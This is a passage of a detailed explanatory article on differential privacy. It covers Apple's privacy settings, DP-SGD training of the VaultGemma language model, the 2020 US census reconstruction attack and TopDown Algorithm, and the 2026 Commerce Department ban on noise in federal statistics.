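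Apple disputed the findings. It told Wired that the researchers had added up the epsilons for different kinds of data as though someone could link them, and that it neither correlates those kinds of data nor builds profiles of individuals over time. It added that users have to opt in. Apple's argument has some force, because an attacker who can't tell which reports came from the same phone will find it much harder to combine them. But users then have to trust how Apple handles the reports, which local differential privacy was meant to make unnecessary. Aleksandra Korolova replied that Apple could change its other safeguards without users knowing. Brogan's *Privacy gaps in Apple's data collection scheme revealed* describes later work at Imperial College London showing that an attacker could infer a person's political leanings and preferred emoji skin tone from such data.

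Apple published its settings for iOS 11 in its *Differential Privacy Overview*, which gives an ε of 4 for emoji and 2 for the types of health data people edit, with one report a day for each. The reports contain no identifiers, and Apple keeps them for at most 18 months. The ε for emoji is higher than the 1 that Tang and colleagues had found, and a year of daily reports brings the total to 1,460. With the settings published, anyone can now calculate that total without reverse-engineering the software.

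### Training a model with noisy gradients

A language model can memorize parts of its training data and repeat them to users. Training normally works by stochastic gradient descent. At each step, the computer takes a batch of examples, calculates how a small change to each of the model's parameters would reduce the error on them (the gradient), and adjusts the parameters accordingly. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016) set out the private version, DP-SGD:

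1. Draw a random batch, including each example with the same small probability.
2. Calculate a separate gradient for each example. If its length exceeds a limit C, shrink it to length C. With C = 1, the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8).
3. Add up the shrunken gradients, add Gaussian noise in proportion to C, and divide by the batch size.
4. Adjust the parameters, and have an accountant add this step's privacy loss to the running total.

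Nobody knows in advance how much one example could change the gradient, so the second step, called clipping, limits the size of each example's gradient to C. Adding or removing an example then changes the sum of the gradients by at most C, so C is the sensitivity. Ordinary training often clips the average gradient for stability, but that doesn't separately limit each example's contribution. The finished model is calculated from the noisy gradients, so releasing it causes no further privacy loss.

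Choosing batches at random also greatly reduces the privacy loss. Suppose a step has ε = 1 and includes Alice's example with probability 1%. If some output has probability Q without her example in the training data, its probability with her example there is at most 0.99Q + 0.01eQ, or about 1.017Q. The ε for that step falls from 1 to about 0.017. This works only if the attacker doesn't know which examples were in the batch. According to *Lap2* (2026), the total ε over a training run grows with the sampling fraction times the square root of the number of steps.

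Google's VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters, shows how much a privacy guarantee can depend on random sampling. The VaultGemma Team (2025, *VaultGemma*) trained it from scratch with DP-SGD on 13 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), divided into roughly 13 billion sequences of 1,024 tokens. Training took 100,000 steps, with a batch of about 518,000 sequences in each, so a given sequence had about a 1 in 25,000 chance of being in any one batch and was used about four times on average. The noise's standard deviation was only 0.61 times the clipping limit. If every sequence had been in every batch, the zCDP formula would give a total ε of about 136,000. With random sampling, the team's accountant gave an ε of at most 2.0, with a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰.

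The code has to sample data the way the proof assumes. In an announcement also titled *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) write that the team first loaded data in uniform batches, then switched to including each sequence independently at random to get the best guarantee with the least noise. The resulting batches vary in size, which the hardware handles poorly, so the software pads or trims them to a fixed size, and the privacy accounting allows for this.

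### The price in performance

The noise added to each batch has a fixed size, so averaging over a larger batch reduces its effect. Sinha and McKenna therefore recommend training a much smaller model with much larger batches than is usual without differential privacy. Even so, VaultGemma performs only about as well as nonprivate models from five years earlier.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
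|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (easy science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

VaultGemma falls furthest behind Gemma 3, its closest non-private counterpart, on factual questions. That is roughly what the guarantee implies, because a model that barely depends on any single training sequence can't learn a fact that appears in only one.

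A company can avoid most of the drawbacks of private training by starting with an ordinary model and using DP-SGD only to fine-tune it on the company's own data. The VaultGemma Team object that this leaves the original training data unprotected, including anything the model has already memorized. Private fine-tuning can also make a model's claims less accurate. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, fine-tuned a model with 6 billion parameters on Wikipedia articles, had it write articles on the same topics, and checked its claims automatically. For articles about AI that the original model had never seen, 37.7% of claims were correct after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. The original model scored 32.9%, so fine-tuning at ε = 8 produced no measurable improvement on this test. The privately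 trained models made up false facts in place of the ones they had failed to learn.

No larger language model trained from scratch with differential privacy seems to have appeared since VaultGemma's release. Ramesh and colleagues still used VaultGemma as their example of private pretraining in September 2026.

### What one ε covers

VaultGemma's ε of 2 is close to the lifetime ε for a Chrome homepage and below Apple's ε for emoji, but the three guarantees protect different things.

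| System | ε | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome homepage | 2.04 | All reports on one unchanged homepage |
| Apple emoji, iOS 11 | 4 | One report, with one allowed per day |
| VaultGemma | 2 | One sequence of 1,024 tokens, over the whole of training |

A guarantee's privacy unit is what it protects, which can be a single event (such as typing one emoji), everything a person does in a day, or everything they ever contribute. If a person's writing fills 100 of VaultGemma's sequences, basic composition for groups gives an ε of 200 for that person, which is no protection. Google's data preparation could include a document up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate unit, so a passage in all seven copies has an ε of 14 and a larger δ.

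Sinha and McKenna acknowledge that although VaultGemma essentially has not learned a fact that appears in only one sequence, it can generally supply one that appears in many. They say that protecting whole users would be better where it is clear which data belongs to whom. This is often unclear for text from the web. The team chose short sequences to save computing power and allow larger batches, which made the protected unit smaller.

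Protecting a larger unit requires adding more noise or collecting less from each person, so a company can report a smaller ε by choosing a smaller unit to protect. Apple deserves some credit for choosing a larger unit than Google did. Access Now points out that Google gave each value of each metric its own privacy budget, while Apple made related metrics share one, so every emoji drew on the same budget.

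The epsilons also limit what different observers can learn. Chrome's limits what Google itself can learn about a user's homepage, since Google never sees the true one. VaultGemma's limits what people with the finished model can learn about the training text, all of which Google held.

### Checking the code

A theorem about DP-SGD assumes that the program clips every gradient, draws its batches at random and adds the right amount of noise. Open libraries let a company reuse code that specialists have already examined. For example, the VaultGemma Team took clipping and noise from JAX Privacy and the privacy accountant from another library. Reusing code doesn't remove the risk of error, because someone still has to connect the parts correctly and choose the unit of privacy.

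Auditors can test the finished system by attacking it. They train many models, half with a particular example and half without, and try to guess whether each model was trained on the example. If the guarantee holds, the rate of correct detections is at most e^ε times the rate of false alarms, plus δ. Suppose an attack detects the example in 30% of the models trained with it and wrongly reports it in 1% of the others. Then, ignoring δ and sampling error, ε is at least ln 30, or 3.4. If the developer claimed an ε of 2, either the proof or the code is wrong. *Adversary Instantiation* (2021) used attacks to compute lower bounds on ε for DP-SGD.

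In *Debugging Differential Privacy*, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) audited an open-source implementation of a differentially private training algorithm and found, with near certainty, that it did not meet its claimed guarantee.

An audit that finds nothing is much weaker evidence, because a better attack might succeed. The number of models also limits what an audit can detect. With 1,000 models of each kind and no false alarms, the true rate of false alarms could still be about 0.3%, so even a perfect attack couldn't show that ε is above about 5.8. Training thousands of large language models for an audit would be far too expensive. The VaultGemma Team ran a cheaper test, giving the model the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages and checking whether it continued with the next 50. They detected no memorization, though they did in every earlier Gemma model they tested. But they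 had no comparison model trained without those passages, so the result is little evidence about ε.

A buyer also can't learn from an audit whether the privacy unit is sensible or whether the privacy budget resets every night. NIST's guidelines by Near and colleagues, Special Publication 800-226, cover these choices. They arrange the parts of a guarantee as a pyramid, with ε and the privacy unit at the top and data security and access control towards the base, because each level depends on those below it. A buyer who follows them would ask Apple what its ε of 4 covers and for how long, and would ask Google who could read VaultGemma's training data before the noise was added.

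## The 2020 United States census

The US Census Bureau, like the clinic in the earlier examples, holds everyone's true answers. Title 13 of the US Code, a confidentiality law from 1954, forbids the Bureau from publishing anything that would let someone identify a person's answers. Another law requires it to give the states detailed counts for drawing electoral districts. Census counts also determine how many seats each state gets in the House of Representatives and guide at least $675 billion a year in federal spending.

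The Bureau first used differential privacy in 2008, for OnTheMap, a web tool that shows where workers live and work. According to *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (2022), the Bureau decided in 2017 that its older methods would not protect the 2020 census from known attacks. An experiment on the Bureau's 2010 tables became the main public evidence for that decision.

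### Rebuilding the 2010 census

In 2010 the Bureau relied mainly on swapping, in which it exchanged the records of some households with those of similar households nearby. It kept the swapped file confidential. Researchers could get only a 10% sample of individual records, with no area identified if it had fewer than 100,000 people. But the Bureau published tables from the whole file for single census blocks, some with only one resident, because it assumed that tables reveal less than records.

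Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*. They used 34 of the 180 published sets of tables to rebuild a record for each of 308.7 million people, giving their block, sex, age, race and ethnicity (Hispanic or not). The simplest case is a block with one resident. Three tables together give the whole record of the only resident of a block in Yankton, South Dakota, because one shows a single White resident, another shows a man aged 25 to 29, and the third shows no Hispanic residents.

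Reconstructing the records of larger blocks requires a computer. Each published count is the number of records of some kind, so the tables form a system of equations, and optimization software can find a set of records that satisfies all of them. The block tables give the exact number of men and women in each of 38 age bands, so every solution has the correct sexes and age bands, and solutions can differ only in race, ethnicity and exact age within a band.

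Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, objected that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the same tables, so the Bureau had no reason to trust the one it found. Abowd and his co-authors answered by calculating how far any two reconstructions of a block could differ. With ages in bands, 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, have only one possible reconstruction. Nationwide, at most 20.1% of records could differ between reconstructions. An attacker can do the same calculation from the published tables, and so can tell which blocks they have reconstructed perfectly.

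Muralidhar's objection is stronger for exact ages. The rebuilt records matched the original, unswapped census records for 91.9% of people when ages were grouped into bands, but for only 46.6% when ages were exact.

Rebuilt records have no names, so an attacker who wants to add them needs a list of names, addresses, sexes and birth dates. The attacker matches this list to the rebuilt records by block, sex and age, then reads off each person's race and ethnicity. The Bureau tried this with two lists. One came from commercial data bought around 2010, and only 37% of its entries agreed with the census on a person's block, sex and age band. The other took these details from the census itself, to represent an attacker with excellent information.

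The attack gave the right race and ethnicity for 68 million people (41% of those it matched) with the commercial list, and for 208 million (78%) with the better list. Earlier versions of the experiment had given lower figures, about 17% and 58% of the population. John Abowd, then the Bureau's chief scientist, called those results "conclusive, indisputable, and alarming", according to *shots taken shots returned regarding the census motivation for using differential privacy* (2021).

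### Would guessing do as well?

In *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, Ruggles and Van Riper (2021) pointed out that the Bureau had not compared its results with guesswork. They filled 10,000 simulated blocks with people drawn at random from the national distribution of age and sex. A random combination of age and sex matched someone in the block 52.6% of the time. Guessing that everyone has their block's most common race and ethnicity is right for 77.8% of people. Multiplying the two gives a match rate of 40.9%, not far below the 46.5% the Bureau had reported at the time.

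The simulation made random guessing look more accurate than the Bureau's matching method would have, because it let several guesses match the same real person, while the Bureau let each real record match only once. In blocks with fewer than ten people, random guesses still got age and sex right only 2.6% of the time, while the Bureau's reconstruction got all the details right just over 20% of the time. Ruggles and Van Riper replied that 20% is about what someone would get by taking the five-year age group from the tables and guessing the exact age.

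The Bureau's own later comparison showed that the critics were right about the totals. On the commercial list, guessing each block's most common race and ethnicity was correct for 76 million people, 8 million more than reconstruction. *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* argues that such guesses are not an attack, since the census exists to describe neighbourhoods. The headline figures are therefore a poor measure of how much confidentiality the Bureau had lost.

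The Bureau's better argument concerns people who differ from their neighbours. Suppose a block has nine White residents and one Asian resident. Someone who guesses "White" every time is right about nine of them. The tables show the tenth person's race only because that person answered the census, so anyone who learns it from the tables has learned it from that person's data. Differential privacy uses the same comparison, between results with and without one person's record.

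Abowd, Adams and colleagues therefore looked at the 3.4 million people whose race or ethnicity was not the most common in their block, who were the only person there of their sex and age band, and whose block had only one possible reconstruction. The table shows how well an attacker with the better list could do, including when the Bureau applied other protections to the 2010 data. The test of the 2020 system used the settings for a later, more detailed set of census tables.

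| Method | People matched | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess the block's most common race and ethnicity | 2.42 million | 0.06 million | 2.5% |
| Guess in proportion to the block's mix | 2.42 million | 0.49 million | 20.2% |
| Reconstruct from the published 2010 tables | 2.42 million | 2.30 million | 95.2% |
| Reconstruct after swapping 5% of homes | 3.19 million | 3.11 million | 97.4% |
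| Reconstruct after swapping 50% of homes | 2.01 million | 1.57 million | 77.9% |
| Reconstruct after applying the 2020 system | 0.67 million | 0.15 million | 21.8% |

The published tables exposed about 2.3 million people whom guessing could not have exposed. Swapping half of all homes would still have left the attacker correct about three-quarters of the time. The 2020 system reduced the attack's accuracy to roughly that of a proportional guess.

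Critics and the Bureau also disagree about whether this exposure matters. Ruggles and Van Riper say that census answers are not very sensitive and that much the same information is available from voter rolls and property records. *It's None of Their Damn Business* adds that there is no documented case of an outsider revealing an identified person's census answers. The Bureau replies that the same method could expose a same-sex marriage, an adopted child or a household with more people than its lease allows, though it did not test this. The test on race was probably enough for an agency bound by Title 13, because the law makes no exception for answers that seem harmless.

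### The TopDown Algorithm

The redistricting file counts people by 63 combinations of races, by Hispanic origin, by whether they are old enough to vote, and by eight types of living quarters. That makes 2,016 categories for each of 5.9 million blocks, or nearly 12 billion counts, most of them zero.

The Bureau's first design, which the Census Bureau's *deploying differential privacy for the 2020 census of pop and housing* outlines, protected each block separately. The trouble is that the errors accumulate when someone adds blocks together. If the noise in each block is independent, the error in the total for a county of 2,500 blocks is typically 50 times the error for one block. The TopDown Algorithm instead measures the larger areas directly. Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues (2022), in *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm*, describe how it works:

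1. *Add noise at every level.* The algorithm counts people in the nation, each state, each county, each tract (about 4,000 people), each block group and each block. At each level it takes several sets of counts, from the total population to all 2,016 kinds of person. It adds random whole numbers to them, drawn from a discrete version of the normal distribution.
2. *Fit the national figures.* The noisy counts contradict one another, and some are negative. The algorithm finds the non-negative numbers that come closest to them, giving more weight to the counts with less noise. A second calculation rounds the results to whole numbers.
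3. *Fit the states.* The algorithm estimates all the states together, and requires them to add up to the national figures from the previous step.
4. *Work down to the blocks.* It does the same for the counties in each state, the tracts in each county, and so on.
5. *Write out records.* The finished counts become a file with one artificial record per person. The Bureau's existing software makes every table from this file, so the tables always agree with one another.

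Apart from a few exact counts, the later steps use only the noisy numbers, so they cause no further privacy loss.

The fitting makes block totals much more accurate than the direct measurements alone. At the final settings, the noise in a block's directly measured total has a standard deviation of about 89, while an average inhabited block has about 50 people. But in a test on the 2010 data, the finished block totals were off by only 4.85 people on average. The more detailed block counts have much less noise, and the fitting rules out negative numbers and makes the blocks add up to larger areas that the algorithm has measured more accurately.

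The ban on negative numbers also introduces a bias. When the true count is zero, an error can only raise it. In the test, 191,175 blocks with no residents gained an average of 2.7 people each. The totals for larger areas limit the combined population of their blocks, so blocks with large populations tended to lose people. Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues attribute this bias to the requirement for a file of whole people, since the noise itself is as likely to lower a count as to raise it.

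### The counts that stay exact

The Bureau adds no noise to three kinds of count, which it calls invariants:

- the total population of each state, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico
- the number of housing units in each block
- the number of occupied group quarters of each type in each block, such as prisons, dormitories and nursing homes

The state totals are exact because the Constitution requires an "actual Enumeration" for dividing House seats among the states. The others are exact because the Bureau already shares address counts with local governments, which help keep its address list up to date. The Bureau still adds noise to the number of people living in each building or institution. For a 2018 test, it also kept the number of occupied housing units in each block exact (Census Bureau, 2019), but the final system adds noise to that count.

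The Bureau's formal privacy guarantee does not cover the counts it published exactly, such as state populations. If Alice's record moved from Ohio to Texas, both states' totals would change with certainty, so no finite ε could cover them. The Bureau's ε therefore applies only to changes that do not alter the exact counts, such as changing Alice's race or moving her across town. A state total reveals very little in practice, because an attacker would need to know about everyone else in Ohio to work out whether Alice lives there. But nobody has quantified what all the exact counts reveal together, and *Census TopDown* (2022) calls the algorithm's overall privacy guarantees "poorly understood".

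Another, smaller gap is that Bureau staff compared the finished file with the confidential data before publishing, to look for unacceptable errors. A decision to reject the file would have depended on that data without having an ε of its own. The staff found no such errors.

### How the budget rose

The Census Bureau's Data Stewardship Executive Policy Committee set the privacy budget. The Bureau's *Memorandum 2019.25* (2019) described the choice of budget to users as a scale from perfect privacy at ε = 0 to perfect accuracy at infinity. Between 2019 and 2021 the Bureau applied successive versions of the system to the 2010 data and released the results so that users could compare them with the tables they already had.

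| Release | ε | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 test | 0.25 | |
| October 2019 and May 2020 | 6 | |
| September and November 2020 | 4.36 | 0.1885 |
| April 2021 | 12.2 | 1.095 |
| Final redistricting file, June 2021 | 19.61 | 2.63 |

The Bureau deliberately kept the budget low in 2020 while it improved the algorithm. When users complained about errors, it told them in *New DAS Phase* that the fixed budget had caused them and that later releases would not have to use the same budget.

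Staff then looked for the smallest budget that would make the data good enough for redistricting. They required the largest racial or ethnic group's share of the population to be within 5 percentage points of its true share in at least 95% of places with at least 500 people. They tuned the system on 2010 data, because settings tuned on the 2020 data would have leaked information about it. The search took about five months and arrived at a budget of ρ = 1.095, which was used for the main April 2021 release.

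Users still wanted more accurate figures for tribal areas, small towns, race and ethnicity, and vacant homes. In June the committee raised ρ to 2.63. It turned down requests for nearly perfect block counts, on the grounds that no working privacy system could provide them.

The Census Bureau (2021) announced a final ε of 19.61, the sum of 17.14 for the persons file and 2.47 for the housing units file. Its *Disclosure Avoidance System Production Parameters Metrics* gives the same figures, which use a δ of 10⁻¹⁰ and correspond to a ρ of 2.56 for persons and 0.07 for housing units. Adding the ρ values before converting to ε gives a lower total of about 17.4.

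The committee also decided how to divide the budget among geographic levels:

| Level | Persons, April 2021 | Persons, final | Housing, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nation | 5.0% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| State | 14.9% | 35.1% | 0.5% |
| County | 7.6% | 10.9% | 8.5% |
| Tract | 5.0% | 16.8% | 35.5% |
| Block group | 16.8% | 30.6% | 42.9% |
| Block | 50.7% | 4.0% | 12.1% |

The state level needs a share of the budget even though state populations are exact. The algorithm splits each state that has tribal areas into those areas and the rest of the state, and has to measure both parts with noise. This split uses nearly a third of the whole budget for persons.

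Within each level, the committee divided the budget again among sets of counts. For counties, 76% went to the total population. For tracts, 38% went to the total and 47% to race by Hispanic origin. For blocks, 96% went to the full breakdown into 2,016 kinds of person.

The share of the privacy budget given to blocks fell so far that they received less in absolute terms, even though the total more than doubled. The ρ for block-level counts of persons fell from 0.53 in April to 0.10 in the final version, a cut that the announced rise from 12.2 to 19.61 does not show. According to Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues, this better protected people's locations while making the figures for tracts and block groups more accurate.

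The privacy-loss figure of 19.61 covers only the redistricting file. The Census Bureau later chose separate settings for a larger set of tables on age, sex, households and housing, which it planned to publish in May 2023. The census's total privacy loss is therefore higher.

### What so large an ε still promises

By itself, an ε of 19.61 is a very weak guarantee, because it allows an attacker's odds to grow by a factor of about 330 million.

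The bound on ρ is more informative because it limits the probability of a loss anywhere near 19.61 to about one in ten billion, and the average loss to 2.63, which multiplies an attacker's odds by about 14. That is still a weak guarantee for a person's whole record, but most attackers want to know something more specific, and then only part of the budget matters.

Suppose an attacker already knows everything about Alice except which of two blocks in the same block group she lives in, and thinks the two are equally likely. Moving her from one to the other changes only the block-level counts of persons, which have a ρ of about 0.10. On average, seeing all the noisy counts of persons raises the attacker's confidence in the right block from 50% to about 53%. If the attacker instead knows where she lives but not which of two races she reported, the relevant counts at all six levels have a combined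 ρ of about 1.0, and confidence in the right answer typically rises from 50% to about 73%. Both figures assume the attacker knows everyone else's answers, so a real attacker would normally learn less.

The privacy guarantee is therefore fairly strong for location but modest for race. This is consistent with the reconstruction test, in which an attack on the 2020 system's output did only slightly better than a proportional guess.

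### Accuracy and redistricting

Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues measured accuracy by running the final settings on the 2010 data and comparing the results with the confidential file. Total populations were off by an average of 1.75 people for counties, 1.94 for tracts and 4.85 for blocks. For counties with 1,000 people or fewer, the average error was 1.3 people.

The average error was larger for official block groups, at 16 people. Bureau staff drew custom block groups to fit the boundaries of towns and tribal areas more closely. The algorithm measures these custom groups, so it has to build the official ones from smaller pieces.

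An error of five people hardly matters for a county, but it is about a tenth of the average inhabited block's population. Race counts for a single block are even less reliable, because the errors across the 63 racial categories add up to about 8 people. For slightly larger areas, the final system exceeded its target, meeting the standard for the largest group's share in places with as few as 200 to 249 people.

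The most prominent criticism of the system's effect on redistricting came from Christopher Kenny and colleagues in 2021. Using the April 2021 files, they found that the system tended to undercount racially or politically mixed precincts. They warned that this could bias new maps and prevent states from drawing districts with equal populations. They could also still predict individuals' race accurately from the noisy data, so they questioned what the noise was achieving.

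In June 2021 the Bureau acknowledged complaints that errors differed between diverse and homogeneous areas, and said its staff had changed the fitting process in response. It did not accept the criticism about predicting race. Abowd, Adams and colleagues argue that Kenny's team failed to separate what the data reveal about a person from what they reveal about a neighbourhood. In Lincoln County, West Virginia, for example, anyone can guess a resident's race with great confidence because 96.7% of residents are White. They are right about what differential privacy promises, but their reply will not reassure someone who wanted the census to hide their race altogether.

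Later evidence on redistricting is fairly reassuring. Bureau researchers tested the final settings on 73 districting cases from the Justice Department, many of them small, and found the data reliable in all of them. Where a minority group made up close to half of a district, its count changed by only a handful of people, and its share was as likely to rise above 50% as to fall below it. *Census TopDown*, which used reconstructed data from Texas, also found that the noise would not stop planners from drawing balanced districts or detecting racially polarized voting. Figures for single blocks are still unreliable, so users should combine blocks before relying on the counts.

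### Alabama goes to court

In March 2021 Alabama sued the Commerce Department, which oversees the Bureau, arguing that the noise would leave the state with false numbers for drawing its districts. In June a panel of three federal judges refused to block the method, and the Bureau published the redistricting data in August.

Until April 2021, Ruggles and Van Riper write, the reconstruction experiment was documented only in tweets and slides. Abowd then had to file a detailed account of it to defend the policy in court, and Ruggles and Van Riper took the match rates for their critique from that account.

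### Why the Bureau could deploy it, and why people could attack it

After its own staff showed that they could undo the 2010 protections, the Bureau would have found it hard to reconcile keeping them with Title 13. Johnson and Bowen point out in *Commerce's Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis* that it could have published much less detail. States would then have lost figures they needed for redistricting. Few companies face both a legal duty and a demonstrated attack on their own product.

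Differential privacy also let the Bureau publish its production code, which has about 78,000 lines, and every setting, because the guarantee requires only the random numbers to stay secret. Anyone can check the results against the code and settings. For example, the published settings imply that the noise in a county's total has a standard deviation of 2.2, which should give an average error of about 1.7 people, and the average error in the test was 1.75. The Bureau could not publish its swapping settings without weakening the protection, so users of earlier censuses could not calculate how much swapping had changed their data.

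Publishing the budget also gave critics a specific number to negotiate over. A Bureau presentation in *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023) describes the budget as "set as policy, not hard-wired", and the Bureau changed it when tribes, demographers and map-drawers explained what they needed. In *Reply to Muralidhar et al., Kenny et al., and Hotz et al*, Jarmin, Abowd and colleagues (2024) credit outside researchers, including some of the system's harshest critics, with notable improvements to the system.

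That openness hurt differential privacy politically. In 2021, AP reported in *Census releases guidelines for controversial privacy tool* that the method "adds intentional errors" to the census. Swapping had also added errors in 1990, 2000 and 2010, but nobody outside the Bureau could measure them, and they attracted far less attention. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order banning noise from new statistical products covered both methods.

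## The 2026 ban on noise in federal statistics

A ban on noise in new federal statistics took effect on June 4, 2026, under the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), or Department Administrative Order 216-26. The order covers the statistical products that the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which calculates GDP, release to the public. It sorts methods of protecting confidential data into three groups:

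- *Coarsening* means publishing less detail, by rounding numbers, merging groups or giving ranges. It is the preferred method for every product.
- *Suppression* means withholding certain values. It is a last resort, for cases where the law prohibits coarsening or where coarsening would substantially defeat a product's accuracy or usability.
- *Noise infusion* means adding random values to the data. The agencies may not use it for any statistical product.

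The order does not list the techniques that count as noise. According to *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?* (Jarosz, Lee and Dick, 2026), Bureau leaders said at a statistics conference in August that the ban would cover differential privacy, record swapping and most uses of synthetic data (artificial records that imitate the real ones). The Bureau therefore cannot go back to record swapping, the method it used in 2010.

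### One village, three tables

Suppose a village has 43 residents, and Alice is the only one aged 85 or over. If the Bureau publishes exact counts of residents by age and of disability by age, the row for the oldest group shows whether Alice reported a disability. Here is how each method might change the table of ages.

| Age | True count | With noise | Coarsened | Suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
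| Under 18 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 18 to 39 | 12 | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| 40 to 64 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 65 to 84 | 6 | 8 | 7 (65 and over) | withheld |
| 85 and over | 1 | 0 | in the row above | withheld |
| Total | 43 | 44 | 43 | 43 |

The noise here is a random whole number at ε = 1, which leaves a count within 1 of the truth about 80% of the time. Nobody can tell from the published 0 whether anyone in the village is over 85. Coarsening merges the two oldest groups. Suppression has to remove two counts, because if only Alice's were missing, a reader could recover it by subtracting the other four from the total of 43. In this table, coarsening and suppression reveal the same information, that seven people are 65 or over.

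The Bureau could also round counts to the nearest 5, which turns Alice's 1 into a 0, but equal counts would all get the same error. If 100 villages each have two residents over 85, the rounded counts add up to 0 instead of 200. Random errors mostly cancel, so the noisy counts would typically add up to within about 14 of the right answer, provided the Bureau left negative counts unchanged. This is one reason the Association of Public Data Users, in *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products" (DAO 216-26)* (2026), doubts that the order will make data more accurate.

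According to Hart (2026), in *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality*, the Bureau still permits probabilistic rounding, though not for the 2030 census and only if a committee approves each product. A count of 2, for example, would become 0 with probability 60% and 5 with probability 40%. This rounding is unbiased, but it gives no useful privacy guarantee. A count of 0 always stays 0, while a count of 1 becomes 5 with probability 20%, so anyone who sees a 5 knows that the true count was not 0. To satisfy differential privacy, δ would therefore have to be at least 0.2.

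### The case for the order

Commerce Department spokesperson Kristen Eichamer said that "indiscriminate use of noise infusion" had undermined confidence in the department's statistics, according to Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026). She did not respond when NPR, which wrote the story, asked for examples.

Bureau officials made a fuller case in August, saying that noise changes statistics in ways that are hard to explain to users, while people can see what coarsening and suppression have done to a table. This is a real advantage, because the coarsened village table is accurate and readers can see which detail is missing, whereas any figure in the noisy table might be wrong and readers can't tell which. A mayor who knows that a block is empty is unlikely to be satisfied with the explanation that the census put three people there to protect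 someone's privacy.

The other part of the case is about who should decide. Michael Hawes, the Bureau statistician who chaired the August session, said that balancing accuracy and confidentiality "is inherently a policy decision". Hart, who runs the Data Foundation think tank, argues that Bureau staff had long presented the choice of ε as a technical matter when it was a judgement about acceptable risk. That is a little unfair, since a Bureau presentation had described ε as set by policy. But a committee inside the Bureau set it, so it is reasonable for an official who answers to the president to want a say.

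However, this argument supports a larger privacy budget better than a ban. The Department could have prioritized accuracy and told the Bureau to raise ε. At least three speakers at the session objected that the order instead prescribes which methods statisticians use.

### The case against it

Small places could lose the most useful data. Thirty-three counties in Kansas have fewer than 4,000 people, and APDU warns that even county data may be hard to publish for them. A school district that plans classes from the number of children of each age might get only counts for five- or ten-year age bands. Officials could apply to see the confidential data in a secure research center, but many rural governments have no center nearby and no staff to send. John Abowd, the former chief scientist, told NPR that he was "pretty sure most" political mapmakers would find coarsened redistricting data unusable.

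The order could also weaken privacy. It doesn't require the Bureau to publish less, and if the Bureau keeps publishing the same tables without noise, it will expose people to the kind of reconstruction that it carried out on its own 2010 data. Damien Desfontaines, a privacy researcher, says the Bureau chose differential privacy because it kept the data more useful than any other method that stopped the attack. If that is right, any permitted method will either protect people less or make the data less useful. In *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, he expects future releases to be useless compared to past ones or "incredibly unsafe".

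The order took effect immediately and without public comment. The Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026) calls this unprecedented, as far as the center's staff know. Before the 2020 census, the Bureau spent two years releasing test files and changed its settings when users complained. In the Population Association of America's *Statement on Commerce's Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), five professional associations objected to the order's lack of transparency.

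Some critics think the real aim is political. Jarosz and colleagues describe leaked plans for the 2030 census that cite the order as a reason to drop questions on race, ethnicity and sexual orientation. Bureau officials denied any political objective.

### What has happened since

The ban first disrupted the American Community Survey (ACS), a large yearly survey of households that covers income, education, housing and other topics. In August the Census Bureau (2026) said it could not yet give a date for the 2025 one-year figures because it was still looking for a way to publish them that complied with the order. The Census Project (2026), a coalition of over 800 organizations, complained in a letter to the Commerce Secretary. The figures came out on October 29, about seven weeks later in the year than the previous set.

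The tables were less damaged than many users had feared. CTData's *The Census Bureau Has Implemented a New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) compared a sample of them with those of the previous four years and found no conclusive evidence of a systematic loss of data. But the tables cover only areas with at least 65,000 people, or 20,000 for a few tables.

The five-year ACS figures, which cover areas as small as neighbourhoods, will be a harder test. The Census Bureau (2026) said on December 4 that it was working towards a release in January 2027, the same month of the year in which the previous set was due (Census Bureau, *2024 Data Release Schedule*, 2025). Only one of the five years in the new file falls under the new rules. Jarosz and colleagues expect the 2029 five-year file to be the first with no noise at all.

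The Census Bureau has had to redo its research plans for the 2030 census. Its *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) promises a demonstration product in mid-2027, so that the public can comment before the Bureau settles its methods. Officials said the product would include a simulated version of the confidential file, which outsiders could use to check how accurate the published tables are and how well they protect people. They also warned that the last redistricting file without noise dates from 1980. That file had less detail on race, no counts of people old enough to vote, and block data for only some areas.

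Several kinds of work are exempt:

- Anything the Bureau has already published, including the 2020 census, stays as it is.
- Researchers may use noise in working papers, journal articles and conference talks, as long as they add a disclaimer that their views are their own.
- The Bureau can keep using internal files that already contain noise, if it adds no more.
- Longitudinal Employer-Household Dynamics, the program behind OnTheMap, will keep its noise for now, because agreements with about a dozen states require it.

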